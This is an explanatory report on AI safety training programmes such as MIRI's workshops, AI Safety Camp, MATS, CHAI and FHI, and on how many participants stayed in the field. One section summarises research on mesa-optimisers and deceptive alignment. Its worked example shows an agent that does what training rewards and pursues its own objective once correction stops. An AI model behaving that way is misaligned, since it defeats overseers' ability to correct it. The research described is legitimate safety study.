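MIRI, the research charity that helped CHAI launch its internship, ran the summer programme with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that teaches people to notice their biases and reason more carefully. The first one, in July 2015, lasted three weeks. The organisers admitted it was a last-minute idea and said they would go ahead only if they found at least 14 good participants. They looked for mathematical ability but set no formal entry requirements.

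By 2019 the programme lasted about two weeks. MIRI (2019) invited mathematicians and programmers to a retreat from 9 to 24 August in Bodega Bay, on the Californian coast two hours' drive from Berkeley. Food and lodging were free. Participants had to stay on site, with no other commitments during the retreat and no large deadlines just after it. Finalists had one or two Skype interviews, and MIRI promised decisions within a month of the application deadline.

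The MIRI Summer Fellows Program consisted of an overview of CFAR's reasoning techniques, an introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety, and several days of research alongside MIRI staff. MIRI wanted participants to understand why leading researchers disagreed and to be able to judge proposed solutions for themselves. MIRI did not assign each person a mentor or ask for a finished paper. The subject matter was also narrower than CHAI's. In a comment on the event's online listing, colm, its contact at MIRI, said it was aimed mostly at people interested in "embedded agency", the theory of agents that are part of the world they are reasoning about.

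In 2018, the organisers called the programme the AI Summer Fellows Program and ran it for 18 days. MIRI received more than 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before (MIRI, 2018), so the share of applicants who could get in fell from 40% to less than 18%.

University researchers also attended independent workshops. Daniel Filan, one of CHAI's first internship supervisors, attended in 2018, discussed alignment problems with participants and told them about CHAI. According to CHAI (2018), Filan also taught about 30 students at a separate summer school that August. Some participants may have first encountered a university group through an independent workshop.

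### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

MIRI and CFAR's other programme, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), was for people who could program but had not necessarily done AI safety research. Many participants came from the functional programming community, whose members write software in a style close to mathematics. MIRI thought this mathematical way of thinking suited the problems.

MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days of talks, classes, discussions and walks, again in Bodega Bay. Colm gave the length as five days, perhaps counting travel. The classes covered reasoning techniques, forecasting, different views of where the technical problems lay, and possible research directions. Participants had no project or supervisor, and nobody expected them to produce anything.

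Applicants filled in a form and talked to the staff about their interests. MIRI paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world. A software engineer with a full-time job could take a few days off for the workshop, but would probably have to resign to spend three months at CHAI.

One organiser said the workshops had run about nine times a year since February 2018, with around 15 people at each of the more recent ones. Colm put the frequency at about one every two months. At 15 participants per workshop, these estimates imply between 180 and 270 places by early 2020. That is many more people than CHAI or FHI trained in the same period, though each participant received far less training.

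MIRI also used workshops to find staff. Its September 2018 update described a series of invitation-only workshops, run with CFAR, for possible future employees with strong engineering backgrounds. These were probably early AIRCS workshops, since the organisers, format and dates match. At least one participant later joined MIRI. An employer can learn more about a candidate in four days than in an interview, and the candidate also learns about the employer.

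The last workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic. As of 2023, MIRI was not planning any more.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp began with Linda Linsefors, who wanted to find people to do AI safety research with. Linsefors took the idea to an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017 and soon had a team of volunteers. The team held its first camp in Gran Canaria five months later.

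*AI Safety Research Camp*, the volunteers' original plan, proposed a small trial in Gran Canaria followed by a camp for about 20 people in the summer. They booked a flat for 12, but 32 people applied, most with good applications, so the organisers rented a whole hostel instead and ran the full camp in April 2018. They offered every applicant an interview and accepted 25, of whom 21 could come.

The participants proposed the research topics themselves and formed five teams around the most popular ones. They prepared online for about six weeks, reading papers or writing proposals, so that they could start work when they arrived. The camp lasted ten days, with roughly seven for research. Midway through, the organisers ran sessions to help teams that were stuck. Some participants found these surprisingly useful, but the sessions took up research time. The organisers recommended making them optional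 and holding them in the evening.

The camp had no teachers. It was meant for people who already cared about AI safety and knew enough to begin, and the organisers did not try to persuade others to join the field. Two experienced mentors from CFAR's workshops helped with personal problems and disagreements, though few arose.

Expert supervision was harder to arrange. The organisers planned for a more experienced researcher to advise each team, but many senior researchers were slow to answer emails. The organisers could not be sure what expertise a team needed until it had chosen a topic, and by then replies might come too late. In the end the teams had to look for advisers themselves.

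Unlike CHAI, the camp did not need a mentor for each participant, because participants mainly supervised one another. But like some of FHI's scholars, they might have no one who could judge their work. The camp lasted ten days, so they had little time to notice that a question was bad and choose a better one.

Each team was supposed to produce work that could lead to a published paper. A month after the camp, one team was writing a paper, another was contributing code to a public set of small test environments for AI safety, and a third had received money from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to continue its project. The organisers had hoped that at least three participants would get funding or a research job within a year, and reported reaching this target in less than a month. But many participants were already junior researchers, so some might have found a position without the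 camp.

The whole event cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, not counting some items the organisers paid for themselves. A CHAI intern's stipend would now pay for roughly twenty places at that price. The low cost depended on unpaid work, and most of the organisers were too exhausted to lead a second camp. Some participants took over and ran one in Prague that October with a Czech effective altruism group.

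The camp has changed a great deal since then. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes a later edition that ran online for four months, with six teams. The first organisers suggested a limit of four people per team after a team of five found its topic too small and split in two. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists 23 members for a single project at the tenth camp. Someone in a group that large can learn a lot, but a future employer will find it hard to tell what they contributed.

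### MATS and the move away from Stanford

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) began under the name of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which it still carried in 2022. It later became independent and dropped "SERI" from its name.

It is unclear exactly when MATS left SERI, or why. Leaving was probably easy, though, because BERI already handled much of the money outside Stanford and the mentors did not have to be Stanford professors. The programme also covered only AI, unlike SERI's own fellowship.

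MATS resembles CHAI's internship in its basic format. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, recommends MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors for a first research project. Mentors can come from AI companies, and according to MATS's *Deceptive Alignment*, they include Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose group studies whether an AI system might secretly manipulate its own training.

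MATS is also much larger than the university programmes. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) puts the total at several hundred scholars since 2021. Even 300 scholars would average about 60 a year, almost three times the number of interns at CHAI in 2025. The total does not show current cohort sizes or how many applicants MATS rejects. The paper still describes the total as small compared with the need for skilled people, and discusses IT consulting firms as another source of them.

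The move complicates any comparison between university and independent programmes. A scholar who joined MATS in 2022 would count as a university participant and one who joined in 2026 would not, even if both had the same mentor and did similar work. If the 2026 scholar were more likely to stay in the field, that would be very weak evidence about the value of a link with Stanford.

Independent organisations now also offer longer, paid programmes. MIRI's Technical Governance Team planned an eight-week, mostly remote fellowship for early 2026 with a stipend of $1,200 a week. The total of $9,600 is more than SERI pays its fellows for ten weeks. The early workshops were short and unpaid because their organisers had little money or wanted to reach people with jobs, not because they worked outside a university.

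### The programmes side by side

The table compares the three university programmes with the three early independent ones. The last column gives the next step each programme seemed designed for, because participants' actual careers varied widely.

| Programme | Duration | Pay | Selection rate | Supervisor | Credential | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI internship | 12–16 weeks | $3,500–$5,000 a month (2024) | No figure | Mentor, usually a PhD student | None, sometimes a paper | PhD or research job |
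| FHI Research Scholars Programme | 2 years | £32,236–£36,609 a year (early advertisement) | 4–6% | Personal adviser and a board chosen by the scholar | Oxford job, but no degree | Research, policy or grant-making |
| SERI summer fellowship | 10 weeks | $7,500 (2020) | About 9% (2022) | Mentor, weekly | None | Further study or another research project |
| MIRI Summer Fellows Program | 16–18 days (2018–2019) | None, but free food and lodging | 40% (2017), under 18% (2018) | MIRI staff, for the whole group | None | Alignment research, possibly at MIRI |
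| AI Risk for Computer Scientists | 4–5 days | None, but free food, lodging and travel | No figure | None | None | More study, or a job at MIRI |
| AI Safety Camp (first camp) | 10 days, after 6 weeks online | None | 78% | Outside advisers, if the team found any | None, sometimes a paper | Continuing the project |

The selection rates are only roughly comparable. FHI's and SERI's are based on people who took part, MIRI's on places, and the camp's on people accepted. The camp's rate would fall to 66% if it were based on those who came. A high rate does not mean a programme accepted weak applicants. The first camp was new, unpaid and on an island, so people with only a passing interest were unlikely to apply.

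The table has no application figures for CHAI, so we cannot tell whether CHAI selected its interns more carefully than MIRI selected people for its summer programme. The table also lacks an acceptance rate for AIRCS, but that rate might not mean much, since MIRI invited some participants itself.

None of the six programmes awarded a degree, so their credentials differed less than their hosts might suggest. FHI's scholars could at least say that Oxford had employed them for two years. For everyone else, a reference was probably worth more than a certificate. The longer programmes had a clear advantage here, because a mentor who has supervised somebody for three months can describe how they deal with a failed experiment, while a workshop instructor who met them for four days usually can't.

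The short workshops let people find out whether they liked the subject before giving up a summer or a job. Many people could reasonably do a workshop first and an internship later. Some did several programmes, which makes it hard to tell which one led to their work.

### Who can claim "Risks from Learned Optimization"?

A 2019 paper on AI alignment is a good example of this difficulty. The Future of Humanity Institute lists it among work by research scholars. Its five authors have links to several organisations, and MIRI supported the research.

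*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes training as a kind of search. A computer tries many versions of a model, moving towards those that score well on some objective. The resulting model might also search, for example by comparing plans and choosing the best. The paper calls such a model a "mesa-optimiser", from a Greek word for "below", because one search has produced another beneath it. The model's own objective may differ from the one used in training.

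Suppose an agent learns to find its way through mazes where every door is red, and training rewards it for reaching a door. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will get the same scores, so we can't tell from the scores which one training has produced. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent goes to a door, while the second uses its navigation skill to reach a red object instead.

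Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" to mean the task of matching the model's objective to the training objective. "Outer alignment" is the task of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. CHAI's work on inferring preferences from an unbroken vase mostly concerns outer alignment. Solving outer alignment would not be enough if the trained model ended up with a different objective.

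The most worrying case is what the paper calls deceptive alignment. In its example, an agent runs through a small grid five times. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two runs are training, and after that nobody changes the agent. If it goes to B in the first run, training corrects it and it goes to A in the other four, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in both training runs, training doesn't change its objective, and it can go to B in the last three. An agent that understood this would therefore do what training rewards until training was over.

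This argument holds only if the agent's objective covers later runs as well as the current one, the agent knows what training rewards, and it expects the threat of correction to end. The paper argues that these conditions are possible but does not show that they are likely. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Filan's podcast, Hubinger was fairly confident that trained models would carry out searches but less certain about deception, partly because there were no examples of it at the time.

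According to Hubinger's CV, the best account of how the paper began, Hubinger had the idea, organised a research group and started work on the paper during an internship at MIRI. The CV dates this internship to May–August 2017, but lists an internship at Google in the same months. The MIRI internship was more likely in 2018, because CHAI (2018) lists Hubinger among MIRI's participants at a weekend workshop for CHAI and MIRI interns in August 2018.

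The paper therefore started at MIRI in the summer, but apparently not as a project of the Summer Fellows Program, which Hubinger lists separately as an event attended in 2018 and 2019. If the internship was in 2018, the 18-day programme fell in the middle of it and may have helped Hubinger develop the idea or find co-authors, but there is no clear evidence either way.

The five authors had different connections to the programmes:

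- Evan Hubinger was an undergraduate at Harvey Mudd College in California until May 2019. When the paper came out in June, Hubinger was starting an internship at OpenAI, and joined MIRI's staff that November.
- Chris van Merwijk was one of FHI's research scholars. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that van Merwijk would move to its AI safety team after leaving the programme in 2020.
- Vladimir Mikulik's position at the time is unclear. Mikulik was also an author of the COVID-19 study that FHI's scholars worked on, which suggests a connection with the group but doesn't prove that FHI employed Mikulik.
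- Joar Skalse became an Oxford DPhil student with funding from FHI, according to AIhub's *Joar Skalse*. Those scholarships began in the 2019–2020 academic year, so the funding probably came after the first version of the paper.
- Scott Garrabrant was a researcher at MIRI and had offered to supervise interns there in 2017.

The title page lists the first four alphabetically as equal contributors. Garrabrant, who is listed last and is not part of that group, may have acted as a senior adviser. The acknowledgements include Rohin Shah, who mentored interns at CHAI; Toby Ord of FHI; and Linsefors, who started AI Safety Camp and was at the same interns' workshop as Hubinger in 2018.

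MIRI has the strongest claim to credit for the paper, since it supported the research and hosted the intern who began it. But van Merwijk did as much of the work as Hubinger, and FHI was paying van Merwijk to spend two years on whatever seemed important. Without that freedom, van Merwijk might not have had time for a project that started at another organisation. The paper's basic concern was also older, and MIRI's *New paper* (2019) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano with raising similar concerns.

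MIRI and FHI can both reasonably be proud of the paper, but anyone who added up the two groups' achievements would count it twice. Hubinger could likewise be counted three times as a former participant who stayed in AI safety, once each for MIRI's internship, MIRI's summer programme and OpenAI's internship.

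## Where participants went afterwards

At least five of the ten scholars who left FHI in autumn 2020 planned to stay at Oxford. At least seven of the 30 interns CHAI named for 2017/2018, 2020 and 2021 went on to work on AI safety. Both numbers may be higher, because two of the scholars kept their plans private and CHAI's pages don't list later jobs for most of the interns.

### How to count

Anyone calculating a retention rate has to decide who belongs to the group, what work counts, which date to use, and how to treat people who can't be found.

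Figures for participants' later careers can depend on who is counted as a participant. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, offered 342 people a place on its 2022 alignment course. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* calculates percentages of all 342, including any who never attended. BlueDot could hardly have excluded them, because in 2022 it often had no record of who attended.

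Deciding what work counts is harder. MATS, the independent programme that began at SERI, surveyed its alumni in 2024. One was a postdoc working on other topics who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had returned to a PhD and was trying to turn a MATS project into a thesis. Most people would count the PhD student but not the postdoc. For the university programmes, it seems fair to count research, management and grant-making aimed at AI safety or another existential risk, and doctoral study of these topics. A job at an AI company shouldn't count by itself, since many employees do nothing related to safety.

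Counts of who stayed in the field depend on the date, because people can leave and come back. Michelle Li, a CHAI intern in 2021, worked on self-driving cars at Waymo for two years and returned to CHAI as a PhD student in 2024. Someone counting in 2023 would probably have recorded Li as having left.

Finally, the people nobody can find might be anywhere. Assuming that they all left gives the lowest possible retention rate, and assuming that they all stayed gives the highest. If *N* people took part, *k* of them definitely stayed and *u* are unknown, then:

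lowest rate = *k* / *N*

highest rate = (*k* + *u*) / *N*

The gap between the two is *u* / *N*, the share of people who are missing. Most surveys leave these people out and report *k* / (*N* − *u*), which is a good estimate only if the missing people resemble the ones who replied.

### FHI's scholars

The Future of Humanity Institute announced the next steps of eight of the ten scholars who were leaving.

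| Scholar | Next step in 2020 | At Oxford? | Work on existential risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team, while finishing a DPhil | Yes, at FHI | Yes |
| Chris van Merwijk | Researcher in FHI's AI safety team | Yes, at FHI | Yes |
| Max Daniel | Project manager for the research scholars | Yes, at FHI | Yes, as a manager |
| Carina Prunkl | Postdoctoral fellow at the new Institute for Ethics in AI | Yes | Depends on the definition |
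| Ondrej Bajgar | DPhil offer in autonomous intelligent machines | Yes | Depends on the definition |
| Ashwin Acharya | Analyst at a research centre on emerging technology | No | Depends on the definition |
| Ozzie Gooen | Running the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute on a $200,000 grant | No | Depends on the definition |
| Xavier Tierney | Master's in economics at the London School of Economics | No | Probably not |
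| Two others | Not public | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the eight participants whose destinations are known, three took or kept roles at FHI, and Prunkl and Bajgar stayed elsewhere at Oxford. Between five and seven of the ten (50% to 70%) therefore stayed at Oxford, including three to five at FHI, depending on where the other two went. These figures assume that Bajgar accepted the DPhil offer.

Field retention depends more on judgement. A strict count includes only Nelson, van Merwijk and Daniel and gives 30% to 50%, depending on the two unknowns. A generous count adds Prunkl, Bajgar, Acharya and Gooen and gives 70% to 90%. The choice of definition changes the result by 40 percentage points, while the two unknowns change it by at most 20.

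At least one of the ten leavers came from the second cohort, so these figures don't describe a single year's intake. The range is much wider for the whole programme of 19 scholars. Of the nine who left later, Carla Zoe Cremer was due to start an Oxford doctorate. If the destinations of the other eight are unknown, Oxford kept between six and 16 of the 19 (32% to 84%).

The announcement also gives only the scholars' plans for 2020, so it doesn't show which of the ten were working in the field in 2026. Van Merwijk may have left AI safety since 2020, and Tierney may have returned to existential risk after studying economics. FHI's institutional retention rate for 2026 is zero because the institute had closed, regardless of how its former scholars are doing.

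### CHAI's interns

CHAI named nine interns for 2017 and 2018 but may have had more, since it introduced most of the names with the word "include". The 2021 figures exclude the three collaborators CHAI listed separately.

The table gives each person's last known position after the internship, mostly from profiles on CHAI's website. The final column is a separate count of those whose work was clearly on AI safety.

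| Cohort | Interns | University | AI company | Other | Unknown | Working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/2018 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2020 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 2021 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 21 | 7 |

Beth Barnes founded METR. Alex Turner finished a doctorate, spent a year as a research fellow at CHAI and then joined an alignment team at Google DeepMind. Matthew Rahtz also went to DeepMind, as a research engineer, but CHAI does not say whether the job involves safety. Chris Cundy started a PhD at Stanford on making AI systems reliably do what people want. Johannes Treutlein and Erik Jenner both became PhD students at CHAI in 2022.

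Seven of the nine people with a known position (78%) were working on AI safety. This figure should not be applied to all 30, because six of the nine returned to CHAI in some role, which gave CHAI a reason to write about them again. An intern who joined a bank would have had no new profile. The six were Turner, Treutlein, Jenner, Li, Steven Wang, who worked there as an engineer until 2021, and Pavel Czempin, who started a PhD in Los Angeles and returned as an intern. If Rahtz and Wang are counted as outside the field, the share of all 30 working on AI safety could be anywhere from 23% to 93%, depending on what the 21 people with no known position were doing.

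The profiles also don't reliably show what people are doing now. CHAI has added a student who started in autumn 2025 but still describes Treutlein, who started in 2022, as a first-year. Barnes's profile lists nothing after OpenAI. Turner has two profiles, one as a scientist at Google DeepMind and one as a fourth-year doctoral student. An old profile isn't evidence that someone left AI safety, so the 21 should be counted as unknown.

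At least four of CHAI's eight interns from 2020 went on to write papers on the projects CHAI had described that summer. Eric Michaud's was about interpreting learned reward functions, and Charlotte Roman's was about cooperation between agents. This suggests that a good share of the projects produced something, but a paper can appear long after its author has moved on. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, an intern in 2021, had a paper on the theory of reward learning at a leading conference in 2023. It had the same subject and collaborators as the internship, so it is little evidence of what Farrugia-Roberts was doing by then.

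The evidence is slightly stronger for Yawen Duan, another 2021 intern. Duan helped write a paper on beating superhuman Go programs with a strategy that, according to Russell, no human player would fall for. The paper first appeared in late 2022, more than a year after the internship began. Duan was probably still doing some safety research then, though Duan's main job could have been anything.

Some interns announced plans that could have taken them out of AI safety, at least for a time. Rafael Albert was going to work as a trading intern before graduate study in machine learning, and Joe Benton was about to start an Oxford doctorate in statistical machine learning.

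### CHAI's PhD graduates

CHAI has published much more about its doctoral students than about its interns. The students' careers don't show what interns went on to do, because the students spent years at Berkeley and interns usually spent three or four months.

*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) listed the destinations of six students it described as having finished PhDs between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, but one of them, Karthika Mohan, had been a postdoctoral researcher. A later report named four more graduates. Of the nine PhD graduates, five first took university posts, two joined DeepMind, one joined the self-driving car company Cruise, and Adam Gleave went to FAR AI, a new AI safety research organisation that Gleave had founded.

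At least two of the five have since left academia. Vael Gates moved from a postdoctoral post at Stanford to FAR AI, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert moved from one at Cornell Tech to run a company, Hortus AI. Postdoctoral posts are temporary, so first jobs overstate how many people stayed at universities.

CHAI's alumni list has 15 former PhD students, going back to people who finished in 2017:

- Five work at AI companies: two at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Meta.
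- Five work at AI safety organisations outside universities, including Gleave, Gates and Daniel Filan, who manages research at MATS.
- Three are professors, at Stanford, MIT and Princeton.
- Two work at other companies.

Only three of the 15 stayed in academia. At least seven work on AI safety. These are the five at safety organisations, plus Rohin Shah, who joined a safety team at DeepMind, and Sam Toyer, who joined one at OpenAI. This list isn't complete either, since Scott Emmons, another Berkeley graduate now at Google DeepMind, appears among CHAI's affiliates instead.

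Professors are hard to classify because they can study several subjects at once, so in 2020 Russell counted their papers instead. Since July 2016, 33 of Dorsa Sadigh's 44 papers (75%) and 12 of Jaime Fernández Fisac's 21 (57%) had been directly related to CHAI's research goals. These percentages are more informative than a yes or no, although CHAI decided which papers counted and had an interest in the result.

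### SERI's fellows

The evidence on SERI's fellows is mostly about their intentions. The 2022 fellows put their chance of spending five years on existential risk at about 80%. Nobody can check that estimate before 2027, and checking it would require finding the fellows and asking them.

SERI's first fellows are even harder to judge because some of them could still be students. A list of project titles shows what some of SERI's roughly 70 participants in 2021 studied that summer, but not what they did next. Without a follow-up, their retention rate is unknown.

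### Surveys of independent programmes

Several independent programmes have surveyed their alumni. AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which is especially useful because Arb used two methods. It surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of about 249 replied (10%). It also looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had replied.

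In the survey, 17 of the 24 (71%) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. Four (17%) thought the camp had been pivotal in starting their alignment research. Arb also looked people up and found 21 who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. After it excluded those with earlier research experience in related fields, eight (8% of the 101) had plausibly changed direction.

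The rate from the survey was therefore about twice the rate from the search. The survey rate could be anywhere from 1.6% (4 in 249), if nobody who ignored the survey found the camp pivotal, to 92%, if everybody who ignored it did. Arb settled on 5–10%, which seems reasonable, but it had to judge from public records who had changed direction. Arb also had a personal connection with the camp, as Arb's co-founder Gavin Leech was among those who credited the camp with their move into AI safety. Arb presents Leech as typical of the researchers the camp produced.

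MATS got a much better response in 2024, when 72 alumni of its first four programmes (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and another 29% did alignment research independently, which together make the headline figure of 78%. The 49% is a better guide to how many had found a job, because independent research can mean a well-funded project or working alone between short grants.

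MATS also corrected its count of people working to make AI more capable rather than safer. It first reported five people, or 7%, then removed two who hadn't completed one of the four programmes. Two of the remaining three had answered too late for the main analysis, which left one person, or 1.4%. Including the two late replies would raise the figure to 4.1%.

A year later MATS surveyed its alumni again and received 123 replies. It did not report a response rate, but when recruiting for summer 2026 it put its total at 446 fellows. This implies a response rate of about 28%, or somewhat higher if some of the 446 joined after the survey.

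The 2025 results should be read cautiously. The main table covers 106 people and implies that 95% worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a leading AI company. These categories must overlap heavily, perhaps because people on a company's safety team counted in both. The summary beneath the table gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort, but the table's lowest figure for this share is 83%. The summary also ranks skills below contacts and credentials as a benefit of MATS, although improved skills received the most votes. About a third of the 106 came from the two most recent cohorts, who had had little time to leave the field.

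BlueDot searched online for all 342 participants in its 2022 course and added what it learned from a survey in January 2024. It had estimated from their applications that 18 of them, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. By 2024 it could identify 123 who worked on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

BlueDot's rate is for a course rather than a research placement, so it isn't directly comparable with CHAI's or FHI's. But its method avoids two common problems by keeping people who ignored the survey in the total and not counting people who already worked in the field as newcomers. The 36% figure is probably a little low, since some people working on AI safety have no public profile.

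### Why the results look too good

People who still work on AI safety have more reason to answer a survey about it. They may know the organisers, and they have good news to report. Somebody who gave up after two years of looking for a job in the field may not want to fill in a form about it.

MATS's 2024 survey could overstate the share of alumni doing alignment work if those alumni were more likely to reply. Of about 157 alumni, 72 replied, and 56 of those (78%) were doing alignment work. If alumni doing such work were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true rate would be about 64%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 54%.

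Nobody knows the real difference in response rates, and it could be reversed if the busiest researchers ignore surveys. MATS later told applicants that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security, though in another call for the same summer it limited this figure to people who had graduated before 2025. After the 2024 survey, MATS had said it would look up each person's employer separately. If the 80% came from that search, the survey's 78% was close to correct.

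The table shows the same calculation for the groups with people unaccounted for. It shows how uncertain each figure is, but not which programme did best, because the definitions differ.

| Group | Participants | Known outcomes | Rate among those known | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI's 2020 leavers, generous definition | 10 | 8 (80%) | 88% | 70% | 90% |
| CHAI's named interns | 30 | 9 (30%) | 78% | 23% | 93% |
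| AI Safety Camp, including side projects | About 249 | 24 (10%) | 71% | 7% | 97% |
| MATS, 2024 survey | About 157 | 72 (46%) | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| MATS, 2025 survey | About 446 | 106 (24%) | 95% | 23% | 99% |

The programmes look similarly successful among people with known outcomes, with rates between 71% and 95%. The lowest possible rates range from 7% to 70%, mainly because some organisers know what happened to far more of their participants than others do. FHI's range is the narrowest, but it covers only ten people at the time they left.

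Lists of successful alumni are worse than surveys for this purpose, because people are chosen for them because they did well. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows of a programme in Cambridge, with employers such as the UK AI Security Institute and the RAND Corporation. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows, so the list covers at most 13% of them, and it doesn't show whether the rest are doing equally good work. The page also gives conflicting employers for Claire Dennis, Microsoft in a profile and the Centre for the Governance of AI in the list.

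In 2020, CHAI made a similar list of four students it thought likely to make substantial contributions to alignment. All four had accepted jobs at Stanford, Princeton, MIT or DeepMind. CHAI had about 25 PhD students at the time, so the list gives some indication of its best results but very little of its typical ones.

Such lists can also miss successes. In a discussion of *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, an appeal to donors, one of the camp's organisers admitted overlooking two of the four former participants who worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

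## Whether university affiliation kept researchers in the field

To tell whether university affiliation kept participants in the field, we would need to know what the same people would have done if a charity had given them the same mentor, money and colleagues. Nobody can observe both careers, so even a complete record of participants' later jobs would not be enough. We can still ask how a university might have made a difference, and how researchers could find out whether it did.

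Affiliation also meant different things in the three programmes. FHI's scholars were Oxford employees, whereas a group outside Berkeley could have offered interns most of what CHAI did. SERI's first fellows were already Stanford students, so the fellowship did not give them a new affiliation.

### How a university could help

The most obvious benefit of university affiliation is a recognised name on a CV, which probably helps most with policy and academic jobs outside the field, and less with jobs inside it. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, long after it had left Stanford, 30 of the 106 people in its analysis said the programme had strengthened their CV, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. So an independent programme can also provide a credential once employers know it. In 2018 few employers would have known any of the independent programmes, and Oxford's name probably helped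 more. But a good credential also makes it easier to leave the field, because banks and consultancies value it too.

A path into a PhD is a better argument for affiliation, because a charity cannot admit doctoral students. A doctorate keeps someone on a subject for several years, if they can find a supervisor who accepts the topic. Russell reported in 2020 that more applicants to Berkeley's AI lab were mentioning CHAI, and that a record six new PhD students had joined the centre that autumn. Jaime Fernández Fisac, now a professor at Princeton, became interested in CHAI's work after attending a course Russell taught in 2016. At least three of the 30 interns CHAI named later returned as doctoral students.

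Applicants who mention CHAI by name have already chosen its subject and might have studied it elsewhere. A doctorate may also only postpone a move to a company. According to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, 41% of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2011 and 71% in 2022. The share who went into academia fell from 42% to 20%.

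Universities also push people to publish. Andrew Critch's work on cooperation between computer programs is an example. Suppose two programs can read each other's source code, and each will cooperate if it knows the other will. Each program has to reason about the other's reasoning about its own reasoning, apparently without end. Researchers at MIRI conjectured that programs with limited computing power could still settle on cooperation, but found this hard to prove rigorously enough for peer review. Critch began the proof at MIRI and got it through peer review at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

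This is CHAI's account, and Critch might have finished the paper anyway. Independent programmes can help with publishing too. In MATS's 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had sped up a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

Access to senior mentors was a smaller advantage of university affiliation than one might expect. PhD students supervised most of CHAI's interns, and several of FHI's scholars complained that they had nobody senior in their own subject. Independent programmes have since recruited many mentors, and MATS now has about 100 for each cohort of 120 fellows. When the three university programmes began, newcomers had far fewer alternatives.

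Visas probably mattered to some of FHI's scholars, whom Oxford could sponsor as employees. Neither an independent workshop nor SERI's 2022 fellowship could give anyone the right to stay. Companies can also sponsor people. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of research on the careers of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, reports that the US-born share of those in industry fell by 5.5 percentage points, almost entirely because the shares from China and India grew.

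### Making AI safety respectable

CHAI hoped to help the whole field by making its concerns respectable among mainstream AI researchers, and it listed "legitimacy building" as a goal in its 2020 report. It planned to be open about its worries over AI so that other researchers would find it easier to publish on the subject and apply for grants. It sent most of its papers to the most selective general AI conferences. CHAI believes Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whom MIT hired, was the first professor at a major university to get a job with a talk about the risks of misaligned AI. FHI's researchers also began publishing at AI conferences, partly because, as Sandberg recalls, people who built AI systems doubted AI safety involved any real science.

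AI safety is now a more respectable subject. By one count, which used a language model to classify papers, it made up 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019, and 8.3% at the two that had been held in 2026 when the count was made. Only about a quarter of the safety papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the authors seem to be ordinary machine learning researchers, as CHAI had hoped.

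The timing makes it hard to give CHAI and FHI much of the credit for the increase. The share was still only 1% in 2022, then quadrupled in two years, just after ChatGPT made powerful AI widely familiar. Even if the two institutes did cause part of the increase, a comparison of retention rates would not show it, because a respectable field makes it easier for everyone to stay, including people who trained at an independent workshop.

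### What draws people away from universities

Fixed-term posts are the simplest reason people leave, and most of FHI's scholars would have had to go even without the hiring freeze. Sandberg thinks short contracts helped in one way, by attracting people who loved the work and putting off those who mainly wanted a career. If he is right, the contracts made researchers less likely to stay at the institute but may have made them more likely to stay in the field. The early independent workshops offered no posts, so they did nothing about the lack of long-term jobs.

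Slow hiring made it harder to keep people who had done well. According to Sandberg, Oxford's rules made it practically impossible for FHI to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university. The rules sometimes kept out people from under-represented groups. A programme that chooses newcomers for their judgement rather than their degrees will therefore produce some excellent researchers whom its university cannot hire.

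Academic incentives can also draw people towards other topics. FHI faced this pressure in its early years, when money was short. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, and the team tried to deliver what the grant required while keeping some time for the questions it cared about most.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with people at universities and leading AI companies about AI systems that could do AI research themselves. All the company interviewees said their colleagues discussed this regularly, while the academics had often given it little thought. The academics described a sceptical culture, in which peer review rewards criticism and people remember decades of failed predictions about AI. A young researcher who worries about fast progress in AI may therefore still feel more at home in a company.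 Scepticism is useful when it catches bad arguments, but it can also isolate people in a department who work on a new risk.

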